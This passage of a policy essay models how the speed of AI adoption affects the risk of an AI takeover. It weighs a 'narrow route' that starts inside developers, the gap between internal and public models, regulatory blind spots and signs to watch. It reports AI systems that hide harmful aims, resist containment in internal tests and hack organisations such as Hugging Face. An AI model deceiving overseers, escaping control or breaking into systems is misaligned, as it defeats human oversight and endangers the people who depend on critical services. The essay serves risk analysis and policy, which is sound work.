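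This is the best argument for slow adoption as a protection, because the extra years prevent some takeovers instead of just postponing them. The median date of a takeover is a misleading measure of that protection. With p at 0.3, raising L from 15 to 25 increases the narrow route's share of the remaining takeovers from 47% to 59%. The median date, if a takeover happens, therefore moves from 2043 back to 2029, even though a takeover has become less likely. The 5% is a guess, and it would be zero if nobody used the time.

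C, d and L also affect one another. Very capable AI could shorten L by doing the integration work. Slow adoption could delay C, because developers need revenue from customers to fund research. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five imagined futures for British policymakers, includes one called Slow Burn, in which organisations give AI little autonomy and the AI market falls in 2028. Developers then shift effort from improving software to products and infrastructure. But the cutbacks also hold back safety research, so a later C does not guarantee that people are better prepared for it.

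### How forecasters treat the speed of diffusion

Most forecasts of advanced AI predict when machines will become capable of something. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND, found that few methods directly predict when organisations will deploy AI or when it will transform society. In one survey, though, AI researchers forecast both capability and deployment. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

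Taken literally, those answers imply a lag of 69 years, down from 104 in the previous year's survey. The survey is poor evidence for any particular value of L, because the researchers' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, many respondents may not have thought much about diffusion, and the answers date from 2023, well before current models.

Sarma and colleagues treat disagreement about how fast AI will be adopted as separate from disagreement about how fast it will improve. They give forecasts of economic impact their lowest reliability rating and say nobody has a validated model of how capability turns into social change.

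They also doubt that adoption data will settle the matter soon. People who expect fast diffusion can cite the record speed at which ChatGPT gained users, those who expect slow diffusion can cite the missing productivity gains, and each side can explain the other's evidence. The question may stay open until much more capable systems face real barriers to adoption. If L then turned out to be short, little time would be left to prepare.

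### What people could do with the extra years

Slow adoption leaves more time for safeguards that take years to put in place. A legislature may need that long to write a good law on AI in power stations, and a grid operator needs it to train crews who can run the equipment by hand. Slow adoption also lets organisations find mistakes while AI has little authority. If a purchasing system orders the wrong valves during a trial, the firm loses some money and learns what to check.

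Testing can be quicker. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues mention in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Even the narrow route's single year is long enough for many such tests, if developers give outsiders access.

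AI keeps improving while organisations wait. In the model, a hospital that hands over a decision in 2043 instead of 2028 hands it to a system with fifteen more years of development. That system will make fewer ordinary mistakes, but if it has harmful aims, it will also be better at hiding them. Waiting may therefore increase the risk of deception, unless methods for checking an AI system's aims improve at least as fast as the system does.

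Slow adoption can also leave people with less to learn from. The Government Office for Science gives its highest security score to Augmented Growth, a scenario with quite heavy adoption in which dangerous incidents have pushed developers and governments to improve safety. Slow Burn, a scenario with much less adoption, scores slightly lower. Both scenarios are invented, so they are not evidence that incidents would have this effect, but the reasoning is plausible for failures that people notice and survive, which includes most failures of weak systems. The Office also warns in the same publication that slower AI progress could leave institutions surprised by a later breakthrough.

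### The gap between internal and public models

People outside the AI companies can learn only from the models they can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills, a reporter at Axios, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of those interviewed thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

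OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

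The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no measure of the gap. But neither respondent denies that the gap exists, and Anthropic concedes the most important point here. If a company keeps a dangerous model for its own use, the model can't spread through the economy, so L gets longer, but the narrow route stays open because it begins inside the company.

Nobody outside the AI developers has measured how far public models lag behind internal ones. The Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, in which a misaligned system gains control of critical systems, assumes a lag of about six months. Epoch AI has measured a different gap, between models that anyone can download and the best released models that developers keep on their own computers. It put that gap at an average of four months since January 2026. For hacking ability, its *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months.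 The gap between public and internal models could be larger or smaller than either of these figures.

A gap of a few months matters more when models improve faster. If models improve twice as fast as they used to, as METR estimates Anthropic's now do on well-specified tasks, a six-month gap covers as much progress as a year did before. Regulators could then test every public model thoroughly and still be a full generation behind the system they needed to understand.

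Developers can narrow the gap without a general release by giving some defenders experience of strong models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that in the first five months of 2026 developers gave several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity, only to selected organisations. These limited releases leave out most of the schools, water companies and town councils that might later have to deal with similar systems.

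Regulators also have trouble observing models that companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that when a model is released, users complain about it, researchers study it and the press reports on it. None of this happens with an internal model unless the company or an employee speaks up. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in.

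The laws that Kwon and Casper examined only partly cover companies' internal use of their own AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. Regulators don't receive the underlying test data and have no independent way to check the summaries. Both laws also require a review before a model is used "extensively" within the company, but neither defines the word. A bill in the US Congress would ban some deployments, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. An internal model can also change daily between reports, since no customer depends on it staying the same.

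### Slowing adoption or slowing development

Policies that slow or shape adoption act mainly on the wide route. Policies on development can act on both.

| Policy | What it acts on | Effect on the wide route | Effect on the narrow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a person to make certain decisions | Adoption | Lengthens L, if the person really decides | Little |
| Keep trained staff and manual controls | Adoption | Makes reliance on AI reversible | Makes it harder to hold a function hostage |
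| Test models before release | Release | Keeps some dangerous models out of use | None on models that stay inside the company |
| Keep the strongest models internal | Release | Lengthens L | Leaves it open, and leaves outsiders with less experience |
| Let outsiders inspect internal use | Development | Little | Could reveal an attempt early |
| Limit the training of stronger models | Development | Delays C | Delays C |

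Better computer security at power companies and banks belongs to neither group, but it could lower p by making break-ins harder.

Delaying C by a year delays every date in the model by a year, including the earliest. A government that slowed only adoption would have to lengthen L by 1/(1 − p) years to delay the average date by a year. That is 1.4 years when p is 0.3 and 3.3 years when p is 0.7. Lengthening L would not delay the takeovers that the model places in 2029.

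Development is harder to slow than this arithmetic suggests. If one company stops training and a competitor is two months behind, C moves by only two months, so limits would have to cover every developer close behind. Mills reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed such industry-wide limits and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. Endorsing limits is much easier than pausing, so the endorsement is weak evidence that a pause will follow.

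Both kinds of policy also have drawbacks. Slower adoption makes patients and businesses wait longer for useful tools. Sarma and colleagues add that premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and hold back defensive uses of AI. They recommend starting with measures worth having on any timeline, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI where organisations use it, which makes sense if p is close to zero. Someone who puts p at even 0.1 has a reason to want inspections inside AI companies too. Inspections affect only a few firms, compared with millions for rules on adoption.

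### Signs to watch

Each of the three views predicts things that people could look for.

| View | Signs in its favour | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control passes only as fast as organisations adopt AI | Unreleased models improve greatly, but gain no power outside the company that somebody did not give them | An AI system takes over part of a critical function whose operator had not adopted it |
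| A takeover needs few adopters | Internal models work for days without direction and change their successors' training with little human review | Inspectors find that research stalls without people and that the strongest models stay contained |
| Ordinary adoption is how control is lost | Operators let AI decide, stop catching its errors and lose the staff who could replace it | Operators regularly switch the AI off for a day and carry on |

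The first view already has slight evidence against it. Mills attributes several serious incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. If Mills is right, a model can get into an organisation's computers without the organisation adopting it first, though a break-in gives the model far less control than running the organisation would.

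Evidence on the second view is mostly in the hands of AI developers. Charnock and colleagues list what they could disclose:

- how far internal models have pulled ahead of public ones, especially in areas such as hacking
- what share of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to internal models
- how long those models work without human direction
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews

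They accept that publishing some of this could help competitors or speed up the race, and suggest giving the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted auditors. A rising figure would not necessarily mean faster progress. Sarma and colleagues note that companies may have to automate more of their research just to maintain the present pace. Rapid automation would support the second view only if the models also improved faster, and even then it would be evidence about C more than about p.

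Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments can fix thresholds in advance and act automatically when AI crosses them. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests that its designers expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. Sarma and colleagues do suggest that people who expect a long wait should reconsider at certain points, such as when AI does more than half of AI research. That is also a milestone for capability, and a similar one for control might be the first time a grid operator finds that it can no longer run a shift without AI.

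For the third view, the obvious statistic is how often people overrule AI. In the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy scenario, people keep the final say on important decisions but use it less and less. The rate of overruling could fall because people are checking less, but also because the AI has improved. An organisation can plant errors to find out whether its staff are still checking. A bank could slip twenty bad loans into the AI's recommendations. If its staff catch nineteen, they are still checking, but if they catch two, the bank has lost most of its control over lending, however good the AI's other recommendations are.
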